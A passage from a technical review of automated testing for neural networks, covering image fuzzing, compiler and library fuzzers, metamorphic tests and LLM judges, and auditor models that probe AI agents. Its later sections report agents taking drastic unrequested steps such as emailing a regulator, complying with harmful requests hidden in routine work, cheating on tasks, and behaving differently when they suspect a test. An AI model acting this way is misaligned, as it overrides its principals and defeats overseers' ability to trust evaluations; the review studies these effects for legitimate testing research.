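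The held-out failures also closely resemble the images used for retraining. The runs for all the criteria started from the same seeds and used the same transformations, so one run might darken a photograph of a stop sign and another might darken the same photograph slightly more. A network that learned to classify the first image would probably get the second one right, but that would be weak evidence of how it would handle a different stop sign at dusk.

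The check on the original test images is not independent either, because those images were the seeds. Retraining on altered copies of them, with their correct labels, helps preserve the network's correct answers on the originals. The check could therefore miss damage that would show up on new photographs.

Even so, retraining lowered accuracy on the original traffic-sign images by 2 to 3 percentage points, depending on the criterion. The network had misread only about 40 of the 12,631 signs before retraining, and it misread roughly 290 to 430 afterward. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points. But with TensorFuzz's rule for choosing seeds, accuracy on the original images fell by an average of 21 points, and by 43 on CIFAR-100. The overall average of 0.37 evidently excludes those runs.

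The experiment suggests that the networks had trouble with effects such as fog and blur, and that training on these effects helps. It doesn't show how many distinct faults caused the 1.5 million failures, and Vekariya and colleagues leave grouping the failures by fault to future work. If the networks failed mainly because their training data lacked these effects, there could be very few distinct faults.

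### Testing a repair on independent data

Klees and colleagues could identify a bug by its fix because a good fix in ordinary code is narrow. An input length check stops every crash caused by overlong inputs without changing the rest of the program. Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, so it may correct unrelated failures and cause new ones. Two failures that disappear after the same retraining may therefore have had different causes.

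A stronger test begins with a suspected cause, such as a lack of foggy scenes in the training data. The developer retrains the network on the generated failures, then tests it on separately collected photographs of real fog that share no seeds or transformations with the generated images. Comparing it with a second network, retrained on the same number of randomly chosen images, shows how much of the improvement comes from having more data. The developer should also test both networks on new, ordinary photographs. DeepTest's retraining on fog and rain didn't meet this standard because its training and test images came from the same set.

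Fahmy and colleagues gathered new images, used HUDD to select those most similar to the clusters of failures, and added them to the training data. For comparison, they selected the same number of images at random and retrained on the ones the network got wrong. The test images were separate from the original and added training images, and for two of the networks they were real photographs.

| Task | Before | Retrained with HUDD's selection | Retrained with random selection |
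|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.77% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 94.41% | 91.65% |
| Head position | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Points on the face | 44.99% | 75.23% | 72.02% |
| Traffic signs (photographs) | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.63% |
| Eyeglasses (photographs) | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.63% |

The result for head position is good evidence of a real fault. The original training images showed only six simulated faces, and the test images showed a seventh. Adding pictures of two more faces, neither of them the test face, raised accuracy on the test face by 24 points, so the network had evidently seen too few faces.

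But random selection gained nearly as much on most tasks, so most of the improvement came from the new data rather than the clusters. Even HUDD's small advantage may be overstated, because Fahmy and colleagues formed the clusters from failures on the same test images they later used to measure accuracy. The experiment supports retraining as a way to confirm a fault, but the failures were ordinary mistakes on unaltered images, so it does not show whether failures produced by a fuzzer would lead to the same gains.

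## Bugs in the software that runs the network

The software that carries out a neural network's calculations is easier to debug than the trained network itself, whose failures are hard to trace to one fault. A library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow supplies operations like matrix multiplication, and a compiler can rewrite a whole model to run faster on particular hardware. Developers know what this code should compute, so they can confirm a bug and fix it with a small change, as in any other program.

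### TensorFuzz: undefined numbers and lower precision

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) was one of the first papers to apply coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks. Its tool runs the usual loop, but the tester can define a failure as any condition that a program can check.

TensorFuzz measures coverage by the distance between activations, which are the outputs of a chosen set of neurons. It compares each new input's activations with those of the inputs it has already kept. If the closest ones are more than a set distance L away, it counts the new input as new coverage and keeps it. In the running example, the seed (0.8, 0.3) has activations (0.5, 0.1), and the mutated input (0.8, 0.45) has activations (0.35, 0.25). The distance between them is √(0.15² + 0.15²), or about 0.21, so the fuzzer keeps the mutated input if L is 0.2 and discards it if L is 0.3.

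This measure works for any type of network and considers the neurons together. Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage as too easy to satisfy, since 25 random test images can bring it close to 100% on a digit classifier. But their measure requires the tester to find a suitable L and set of neurons by trial and error. If L is too small, nearly every mutation counts as new coverage, and if it is too large, none does.

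The first experiment tested for NaN, short for "not a number", which a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero times infinity. A common source is the cross-entropy loss, which measures a classifier's error during training. A simple version takes the logarithm of each label's probability, multiplies it by 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and adds up the results. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the computer stores it as 0, because the smallest positive 32-bit number is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and multiplying that by 0 gives NaN.

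Odena and Goodfellow deliberately used a badly written version of this loss in a digit classifier that was 98% accurate. No image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but the fuzzer found one that did in all ten of its runs. A random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

A NaN of this kind is clearly an error, because the correct loss is an ordinary number whatever the picture shows. Nobody has to judge whether the image is valid, and a developer can fix the formula. But Odena and Goodfellow planted this fault, so the experiment doesn't show how often such faults occur. The bug would also mainly disrupt training, because a classifier in use doesn't normally calculate the loss.

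The second experiment compared a digit classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a copy that used 16-bit numbers. Developers make such copies to save memory and computing time, for example on phones. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then changed each pixel by at most 0.4 and found a disagreement for about 70% of the images it tried, while random search found none with the same number of mutations.

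Testers have to judge whether each of these disagreements is a bug, because rounding will always change some answers near the border between two labels. In the running example, the input (0.8, 0.4998) has a score of 0.0004 and the label A. A copy that rounds every number to three decimal places changes the input to (0.8, 0.5), which has a score of 0 and the label B, even though both versions calculate correctly to the precision they use.

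Odena and Goodfellow call the disagreements real errors because images so close to their seeds nearly always have a clear label. If so, one version is wrong each time, but it may be the 32-bit one, in which case the lower precision did no harm. A developer deciding whether the lower-precision version is good enough would learn more from ordinary images, on which the two versions always agreed.

A third experiment tested whether a small language model trained on Shakespeare would produce any of the words on a list of ten that it was not supposed to produce. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to produce six of them, and random search got it to produce one. Whether these outputs count as bugs depends entirely on which words were chosen for the list.

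### Building valid models with a solver

To test a compiler, a fuzzer needs whole models as inputs, meaning graphs of operations that pass arrays of numbers to one another. At first the values in the arrays hardly matter, but their shapes do, because a compiler rightly rejects a model that multiplies matrices of incompatible sizes.

Suppose the fuzzer wants to multiply a matrix with a rows and b columns by one with c rows and d columns, then rearrange the result into 2 rows of 6. Multiplication requires b = c and gives a result with a rows and d columns. Rearranging keeps the number of values the same, so the model is valid if

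b = c and a × d = 12

If the fuzzer chose all four sizes at random from 1 to 10, only one combination in 250 would be valid. A solver can return a valid one directly, such as a = 3, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 4.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2022) built the compiler fuzzer *NNSmith* on this idea. For each operation, a person specifies which shapes it accepts and what shape it produces, usually in a few lines of code. NNSmith then builds a model one operation at a time. It picks an operation at random, looks for a place to attach it, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether all the shape conditions can still hold at once.

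Solvers tend to return the smallest values allowed, such as b = c = 1 above, and models with such small arrays would miss many bugs. Once the model is complete, NNSmith therefore adds a random range for each size, such as between 4 and 7 for b. If the added conditions contradict the existing ones, as requiring a to be at least 16 would here, NNSmith drops half of the added conditions at random and tries again.

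NNSmith also has to choose numbers for the weights and inputs. With random numbers, 56.8% of models with 20 operations produced NaN or infinity somewhere, which makes the outputs useless for comparison. NNSmith therefore gives each risky operation a penalty that grows as its inputs move further outside the allowed range. For a square root, the penalty is how far the inputs lie below zero. The tool then uses the gradient to adjust the weights and inputs and reduce the penalty. For models with ten operations, this succeeded 98% of the time and took 3.5 milliseconds on average.

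Odena and Goodfellow doubted that gradients could help find NaN, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being undefined. A penalty on the inputs of each operation provides such a measure. An earlier tool, GRIST, uses gradients to search for NaN rather than to avoid it.

Finally, NNSmith runs the model both in PyTorch and through the compiler and compares the outputs. PyTorch is the oracle because it executes each operation as written and has had more testing. If the outputs differ, NNSmith recompiles the model with optimizations switched off to help determine whether an optimization caused the difference.

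One bug of this kind was in TVM, an open-source compiler. To save work, TVM replaced

(⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i) mod z with (x mod y) mod z

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 5, the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 2. Nobody needs to look at a picture or agree on a label to see that this is wrong.

### Bugs that developers confirmed and fixed

NNSmith found 72 new bugs in seven months. When Liu and colleagues published their results, developers had confirmed 58 of them and fixed 51. Of the 72, 55 caused crashes or error messages and 17 produced wrong outputs. Liu and colleagues counted fixes instead of failing models wherever they could, so their total is much closer to a count of distinct faults than the totals for image fuzzers.

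Several newer tools use language models. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FUEL, which uses two. One summarizes the results of earlier tests, such as error messages and coverage, and the other writes new tests based on the summary. FlashFuzz, from *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025), uses a language model only to write the code that connects a library function to an ordinary fuzzer. *Your Fix Is My Exploit* (2025) presents DFUZZ, which also uses a language model.

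*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AlignGuard, which uses past bugs to create new tests. A language model reads a bug report and its fix, identifies what triggered the bug, and writes a rule for changing existing tests. One rule is to modify part of an array that shares its memory with another. Applying a similar rule led to a program that doubles an array x, copies it into a larger array and swaps two columns of the copy. The compiled version also swapped the columns of x, so the first row of the output was (4, 0) instead of (2, 2).

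Reprise, introduced by Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, is designed to avoid finding the same bug again and doesn't use a language model. When Feng and colleagues ran an older fuzzer, NeuRI, on TVM, its 127 crash reports came from four defects. For Reprise, a person spends about half an hour describing the combination of operations, shapes and settings that triggers a known bug. The fuzzer then replaces any operation that would complete the combination. With descriptions of the most common bugs, crash reports fell from 254 to 25 on TVM and from 594 to 37 on PyTorch's compiler, in one run of each version.

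| Tool | Year | Tested software | New bugs | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSmith | 2022 | TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime, PyTorch | 72 | 58 | 51 |
| DFUZZ | 2025 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 37 | – | – |
| FUEL | 2025 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 104 | 93 | 53 |
| FlashFuzz | 2025 | PyTorch, TensorFlow | 42 | – | – |
| AlignGuard | 2026 | PyTorch's compiler | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Reprise | 2026 | TVM, PyTorch's compiler, ONNX Runtime | 25 | 19 | 7 |

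The confirmed column includes bugs that developers have fixed. The tools can't be ranked by their totals, because each tool tested different versions for a different length of time, and developers have had less time to fix the most recently reported bugs. AlignGuard also looked only for wrong outputs, which are harder to find than crashes. It used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than current language models.

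### False alarms

Maintainers of the code have verified the confirmed bugs, but a fuzzer's raw reports are unchecked and can include false alarms. The paper on Gandalf, another tool for testing these libraries, reports false-alarm rates of up to 58%. Liu and colleagues cite rates of up to 41% for earlier tools that ignored NaN and infinity, values that two correct programs can handle differently.

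Rounding also causes false alarms. Compilers often reorder calculations, which can slightly change the results, so a fuzzer has to allow some difference between the outputs. Feng and colleagues report a bug only if the outputs differ by more than both 0.001 and 1%.

No single limit works everywhere, because later operations can magnify a tiny difference. Liu and colleagues give the example of the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a large input, the compiled version may return exactly 1 while PyTorch returns slightly less. If the next operation rounds down, the outputs become 1 and 0, even though neither program has a fault. Liu and colleagues set a high limit and filtered out patterns like this one, but a high limit can also hide small real errors.

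The distinction can be hard to draw, as with one of Reprise's bugs. The model adds two numbers that almost cancel out, and the compiled version computes the tiny result less accurately. The error is far too small to report until a later operation divides by that result. For example, if PyTorch gets 0.00000001 and the compiled version gets 0.00000003, dividing 1 by each gives 100 million and about 33 million. Feng and colleagues count this as a bug, but a developer could reasonably say that a model shouldn't divide by a number so close to zero.

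Some reports are about missing features. Of NeuRI's 276 crash reports on ONNX Runtime, 272 came from one mathematical function that ONNX Runtime did not support for 64-bit numbers. Feng and colleagues count the missing support as a defect, whereas NNSmith first checks which operations a compiler supports so that it won't report such errors.

A fuzzer that tests single library functions also wastes much of its time on invalid calls. For example, PyTorch's function for multiplying batches of matrices needs two three-dimensional arrays with matching sizes, and should reject anything else with an error message. In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning*, Molina, Naziri and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out invalid calls. For each function, they made 10,000 random calls, noted which ones the library rejected, and trained a classifier to predict rejection from the arrays'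 shapes and the other arguments. When they added the classifiers to an existing fuzzer, ACETest, the share of executed calls that were valid rose from 29.1% to 60.7%, averaged over 41 functions.

This gain is smaller than it seems, because the classifiers also discard valid calls. ACETest produced 58.3 valid calls a second without the classifiers and 42 with them. They helped only with difficult functions, those for which fewer than 40% of the original calls were valid, raising the rate from 13.4 to 17.9 valid calls a second.

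The filter can also discard calls that reveal bugs. Molina and colleagues took 40 bugs that ACETest had found and could train classifiers for the functions behind 22 of them. These classifiers accepted only 72% of the bug-triggering calls. The figure rose to about 90% when at least a tenth of the training calls were valid, but random generation rarely produces that many valid calls for functions with strict requirements. For the batch multiplication function, only about four of the 10,000 calls were valid. The method also assumes that the library rejects only invalid calls, so it can't find bugs in the library's checks.

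### Known bugs that fuzzers miss

The number of new bugs a tool finds does not show how many it missed. To measure that, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) collected 627 real bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow from 2020 to 2022 and ran three fuzzers, FreeFuzz, DeepRel and DocTer, on the versions that contained them. For 257 of the bugs, at least one fuzzer could test the function involved, but the three together found only 22.

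Many of the misses had simple causes. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* lists bugs that produce wrong outputs the tools could not recognize, bugs that appear only when a program calls several functions in turn, and bugs triggered by very large numbers. The largest whole number that FreeFuzz and DeepRel tried was 1,024. A small add-on that supplied extreme values and unusual data types helped each tool find 12 to 14 more bugs.

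The result probably makes the fuzzers look somewhat worse than they were. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues stopped collecting bugs at July 2022 to leave out those that the fuzzers' own developers had reported, so those bugs didn't count in the tools' favor. Some of the runs also failed. DeepRel, for example, produced no tests for the version of PyTorch that contained 50 of its 176 possible bugs.

Newer tools still miss most bugs that produce wrong outputs. Li and colleagues collected 77 such bugs in PyTorch's compiler and ran five fuzzers dating from 2022 to 2025, two of which use language models. They counted a bug as found if one of the fuzzer's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. Together, the fuzzers found 26 of the 77 bugs, and the best two found 12 each.

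None of the fuzzers found any of the 15 bugs in the stage that turns a Python program into a graph. One reason is that most fuzzers run each compiled model only once. Li and colleagues describe a model that should return the next number in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler reused an old graph after the model had changed. A fuzzer that ran the model only once would have missed this bug, because the first answer was correct.

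Earlier testing also missed many bugs. Of the 37 bugs that DFUZZ found, 24 already existed in versions that other fuzzers had tested.

### How many of the bugs affect ordinary use?

No study has counted how many confirmed bugs change the results of models that people use. The number of bugs confirmed or fixed doesn't show this, because a developer may fix a bug simply because the fix is easy.

Some compiler bugs have done harm. Li and colleagues describe one that prevented the language model OLMo from training properly. They also found that wrong outputs from the compiler accounted for 57, or nearly a fifth, of the 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025. Wrong outputs are particularly dangerous because the program gives no warning, whereas a crash usually stops a developer before the model reaches users.

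Fuzzers sometimes find bugs that users would run into. NNSmith reported a fault in how TVM imported a type of matrix multiplication, and a month later TVM users hit the same problem and pushed for a fix. Developers also gave high priority to 14 of AlignGuard's 23 bugs. This is the best available sign that a tool's findings matter in practice. But AlignGuard starts from PyTorch's own tests and imitates bugs that developers had already fixed, so its share of high-priority bugs is probably higher than that of a tool that builds random models.

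Many other bugs appear only with unusual inputs, such as an empty array, an infinite value or a very large integer. A person training an image classifier may never use such values. These bugs matter more in a service that lets strangers choose the inputs, because an attacker can supply whatever triggers them. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues took 179 of the TensorFlow bugs they collected from the library's list of confirmed security weaknesses.

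A team that depends on one network can check a bug's effect more directly by running the same ordinary inputs through the software before and after the fix and comparing the outputs. If the outputs match to within rounding error, the bug probably did not affect the network on inputs of that kind.

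## Generated tests for language models and agents

A compiler fuzzer can compare the compiled program's numerical output with PyTorch's, but a language model's summary of a contract has no such exact reference, because many different summaries would be acceptable. The oracle is usually either a metamorphic relation between two answers or a second model that judges a single answer. To create inputs, a test generator paraphrases a text, adds a sentence to it, or has another model write a whole scenario, rather than altering pixels as in image tests.

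Most generated tests for language models and agents come from fuzzing and search, because researchers have demonstrated symbolic execution only on small Transformers, such as the image classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

Some text mutations, such as swapping letters or adding spaces, take a few lines of code. To paraphrase a seed, testers usually ask a language model to rewrite it. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes more elaborate tools, such as Drowzee, which uses logic programming to help find factual errors, and Sensei, which simulates a user and checks metamorphic relations over several turns of conversation.

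DeepHunter's limits on pixel changes have no good counterpart here, because adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Even a synonym can change the correct answer. Suppose a model reads this text:

*Ash Tower is 300 meters tall and stands at sea level. Birch Tower is 100 meters tall and stands on a hill 500 meters above sea level.*

The seed question is "Which is the tallest building?", and the answer is Ash Tower. The test generator replaces "tallest" with "highest" and expects the same answer. But the top of Birch Tower is 600 meters above sea level and the top of Ash Tower only 300, so Birch Tower is the highest building if "highest" refers to altitude. On that reading, the metamorphic relation gives the wrong result in three of the four possible cases. It reports a failure when both answers are correct, and it passes the two pairs in which one answer is wrong:

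| Answer to "tallest" | Answer to "highest" | Result of the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Birch | failure | both |
| Ash | Ash | pass | first only |
| Birch | Birch | pass | second only |
| Birch | Ash | failure | neither |

Many people would also use "highest" to mean "tallest", so two people checking the reported failure might disagree about whether it is a real one, as they might disagree about whether an unclear digit is a 7 or a 9.

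### Half a million metamorphic tests

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give the substitution of "highest" for "tallest" as an example of a change that keeps the meaning, and in most texts it does. They searched 1,024 papers, collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMorph. They then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2.

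The tests covered four tasks. The models answered questions about a text, decided whether one statement followed from another, rated how positive a text was, and named the relation between two people or things. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates say little about current ones. The differences between relations are more informative:

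| Change to the input | Expected output | Tests | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | same | 11,206 | 10% |
| Different tense | same | 20,249 | 10% |
| Paraphrase | same | 23,262 | 17% |
| Misspelled word | same | 24,217 | 20% |
| Antonyms | different | 18,131 | 27% |
| Keywords removed | different | 23,284 | 39% |
| Two names swapped in a one-way relation | opposite relation | 2,165 | 80% |

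For the relation in the first row, LLMorph leaves the input unchanged and expects the same answer, so the 10% failure rate must come from random variation in the answers or from mistakes in comparing them. Changing the tense produced no more failures than that. The mix of tasks differs somewhat from row to row, but more than half of the failures attributed to paraphrasing might have happened without it.

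Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 reported failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. They sampled three failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so the figure is an average over very different tests rather than the share of all reported failures that are real. The percentage was similar for all three models, which suggests that false alarms depend more on the tests than on the model.

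The most common cause of a false alarm was a mutation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, LLMorph misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. Comparing the answers also caused false alarms. LLMorph scores how similar two answers are with a small language model, which often failed to match replies that both meant "unknown". A model could also give two different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I.

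The tests also missed errors. The seeds had known answers, so Cho and colleagues could identify the ones the model answered wrongly. In nearly three quarters of those cases the metamorphic test still passed, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the mutated input. That share is approximate because the comparison with the known answers counted some correct replies as wrong.

As with image classifiers, even a real failure shows a developer little about how to fix it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, notes that a developer can change the prompt or filter the outputs, but the cause may be in the model itself.

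### Stable failures and chance

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, however the tester words it. If the tester asks the question once in each of two wordings, the probability that the answers differ is

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

The test would report a failure 42% of the time even though the paraphrase has no effect. To find out whether the wording matters, the tester has to ask the model both versions several times. Seven correct answers out of ten for the seed and one out of ten for the paraphrase would be good evidence that it matters, but seven and six would not be.

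Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Of these, 28% failed in all ten runs, 62% failed in at least six, and 8% failed only the first time. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern. But they didn't rerun the tests that had passed, some of which may have passed by chance, and the 10% failure rate on unchanged inputs suggests that chance matters more than they think.

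A stable failure isn't necessarily real either. Among the failures checked by hand, 21% of the real ones occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad mutation. If a paraphrase changes the question, a good model will answer the changed question with "Birch Tower" in every run. Repeating a test filters out chance failures but doesn't correct mistakes in the test. An unstable failure can also be real. A developer will want to know if an agent deletes the wrong file in one run out of ten.

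### Language models as judges

A metamorphic relation needs two answers that a program can compare. For open-ended output, testers often give another language model a single answer and instructions for judging it. When the question has a yes-or-no answer, these judges typically agree with people about 90% of the time. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, reports 92.7% agreement on 300 answers. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

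Judges agree with experts less often on finer scales. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched the experts' combined label in 89% and 92% of cases for two scores, but in only 66.7% for a score with five levels. Nearly all the mismatches on the five-level score were one level apart.

An agreement rate can hide a large share of false alarms. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with people on answers to legal questions:

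| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. But the judge marked 37.9% of all answers incorrect, and people accepted more than a quarter of those. The judge tended to reject accurate answers that left out detail.

False reports make up a larger share of all reports as the model under test improves. This judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and caught 97% of the incorrect ones. If it had the same error rates on a better model that gets only 20 answers in 1,000 wrong, it would report about 19 of the 20 errors along with 147 correct answers. Only about one report in nine would be a real error.

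A judge's error rate may not carry over from one model's texts to another's. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a judge to decide whether generated texts were hateful. The judge disagreed with people on 12.4% of 900 new texts, but on 36% of those written by OPT, an older model, mostly because it called harmless texts hateful.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at seven sets of answers graded on ordered scales, and in all seven the judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Shared errors limit DeepXplore in the same way when it compares networks.

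The human labels are an imperfect standard. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label before comparing it with the judge's. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), this often makes a judge seem to match or surpass people when the people themselves disagreed. If half the raters would reject an answer, the judge's agreement with the combined label doesn't show whether the answer is a failure.

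### Audits by another model

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by running code or sending email. A test of an agent therefore needs a situation for it to act in and results for its tools to return, and another language model can supply both. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, describe how this works in Petri, a widely used auditing tool:

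1. The tester gives an auditor model a short instruction describing the type of audit.
2. The auditor invents a situation and sends the target model its first message.
3. The target replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor reads what the target did and chooses its next move. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. A judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several kinds of concerning behavior.

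Petri works more like a search than LLMorph does, because LLMorph doesn't use the model's answers to choose its next mutation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and use.

A generated scenario can be invalid, just as a generated image can. The human reviewers for *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) rejected scenarios with ambiguous requests, wrong reference answers or unrealistic tool results. For example, if a tool reports that a file is empty and then quotes from it, the agent's next action is hard to judge. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an audit's results can also be sensitive to the background material the auditor receives.

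### Are the scenarios realistic?

People find some generated tests fairly realistic. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), 100 participants rated scenarios written mostly by models, giving them an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism and 3.86 for plausibility. But reviewers had already removed unrealistic scenarios, and participants rated each scenario by itself, which is an easier test to pass than comparison with a real one.

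In a harder comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed a copy of the target model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time. The table shows how often it chose the audit before and after a change to the method. After the change, the auditor writes four drafts of every move and revises each one twice, using comments from a copy of the target model. That copy also picks the draft that looks most like real use.

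| Target model | Audit chosen, standard Petri | Audit chosen, with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the revised audits are easy to recognize as tests. Part of the gain may come from the set-up, because the same model guided the revisions and judged the result, much as one autoencoder did both jobs in Dola and colleagues' experiment. Other judge models did find that the targets expressed less suspicion of being tested, though one target, GPT-5.5, had rarely expressed any before the revisions.

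The more realistic audits revealed different failures. In the standard audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing it had discovered. In the realistic audits, where it could usually reach a responsible person, it raised the matter through normal channels. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits but went along with some that the auditor had placed inside routine work. An unrealistic scenario can therefore produce failures that might not occur in real use and hide others that might.

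A tester can make a model less likely to recognize a test by starting from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's reply and having a new model write one. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of those from traditional evaluations.

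To test agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools they use. At first, a model that compared simulated runs with real ones picked the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model had access to the original run, the project's files and a record of past tool calls. Such data is mostly private, so outside testers have less of it.

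*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also starts from real sessions but lets an auditor continue them. It compares the realism of each audit with that of the original session, which shows whether the continuation made it less realistic.

### Models that suspect a test

Current models often treat an audit as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The model scored at least 6 out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43% of the automated audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. A judge model assigns the score using readings of the target's internal activity, and a 6 means that the readings connect the suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice. As cheema points out, the figure doesn't show whether those choices made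 the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect can be in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick test on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

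Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task. All six did worse in the evaluations than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

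Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling them only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect statements of its purpose both changed the success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. The line in peralice's prompt also hinted at the test's purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect.

A model may fail a generated scenario because it guessed wrong about the test, or pass because it guessed right. Its written reasoning sometimes reveals such a guess, and the tester can then remove whatever prompted it and rerun the scenario several times to see whether the result changes.

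## What generated failures say about performance

The agents that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety evaluations than in similar decisions in real use, so the evaluations overstated how often they fail. Tests from a fuzzer or a solver can overstate the failure rate far more, because these tools search for inputs that fail. The share of tests that fail therefore depends on the search as well as the network. When Huang and colleagues used each criterion to select 1,000 images for the same CIFAR-10 network, the images from one criterion caused 330 failures and those from another caused 957. The difference came from how the images were selected, so neither 33% nor 96% can be treated as the network's error rate.

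### The failure rate in use

To predict how often a system will fail, a tester needs to know what its users will send it. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in use. If the tester sorts those inputs into kinds, then

failure rate in use = Σ p(k) · f(k)

where p(k) is the share of real inputs that belong to kind k, and f(k) is the share of those on which the system fails.

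Suppose again that the true rule in the running example is A whenever x1 is greater than x2, so the network is wrong on an eighth of the possible inputs. The same network can then fail at very different rates for two customers. It fails 12.5% of the time for a customer whose inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, but at most 1% of the time for a customer whose inputs have x2 below 0.5 in 99% of cases.

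For the same reason, the number of faults is a poor measure of reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

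Language models also fail at different rates for different users. Zhao reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the easier test and the rest the harder one, about 13% of the answers will be wrong. If the proportions are reversed, about 41% will be wrong.

The profile itself is usually an estimate. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a range for each share instead of a single number. If m of the M inputs in a usage log belong to a kind, its estimated share lies between

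m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where s is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2, a kind that appears once in a log of 1,000 inputs has an estimated share of 0.1% to 0.3%. A kind that never appears could still have a share of up to 0.2%.

### From 3,000 reported failures to an error rate

Suppose a fuzzer runs 10,000 tests on an image classifier and reports 3,000 failures. People judge 60% of the failing images valid, which leaves 1,800. Half of these images still match their seed's label, so 900 failures are confirmed. These proportions are close to what Maryam and colleagues measured.

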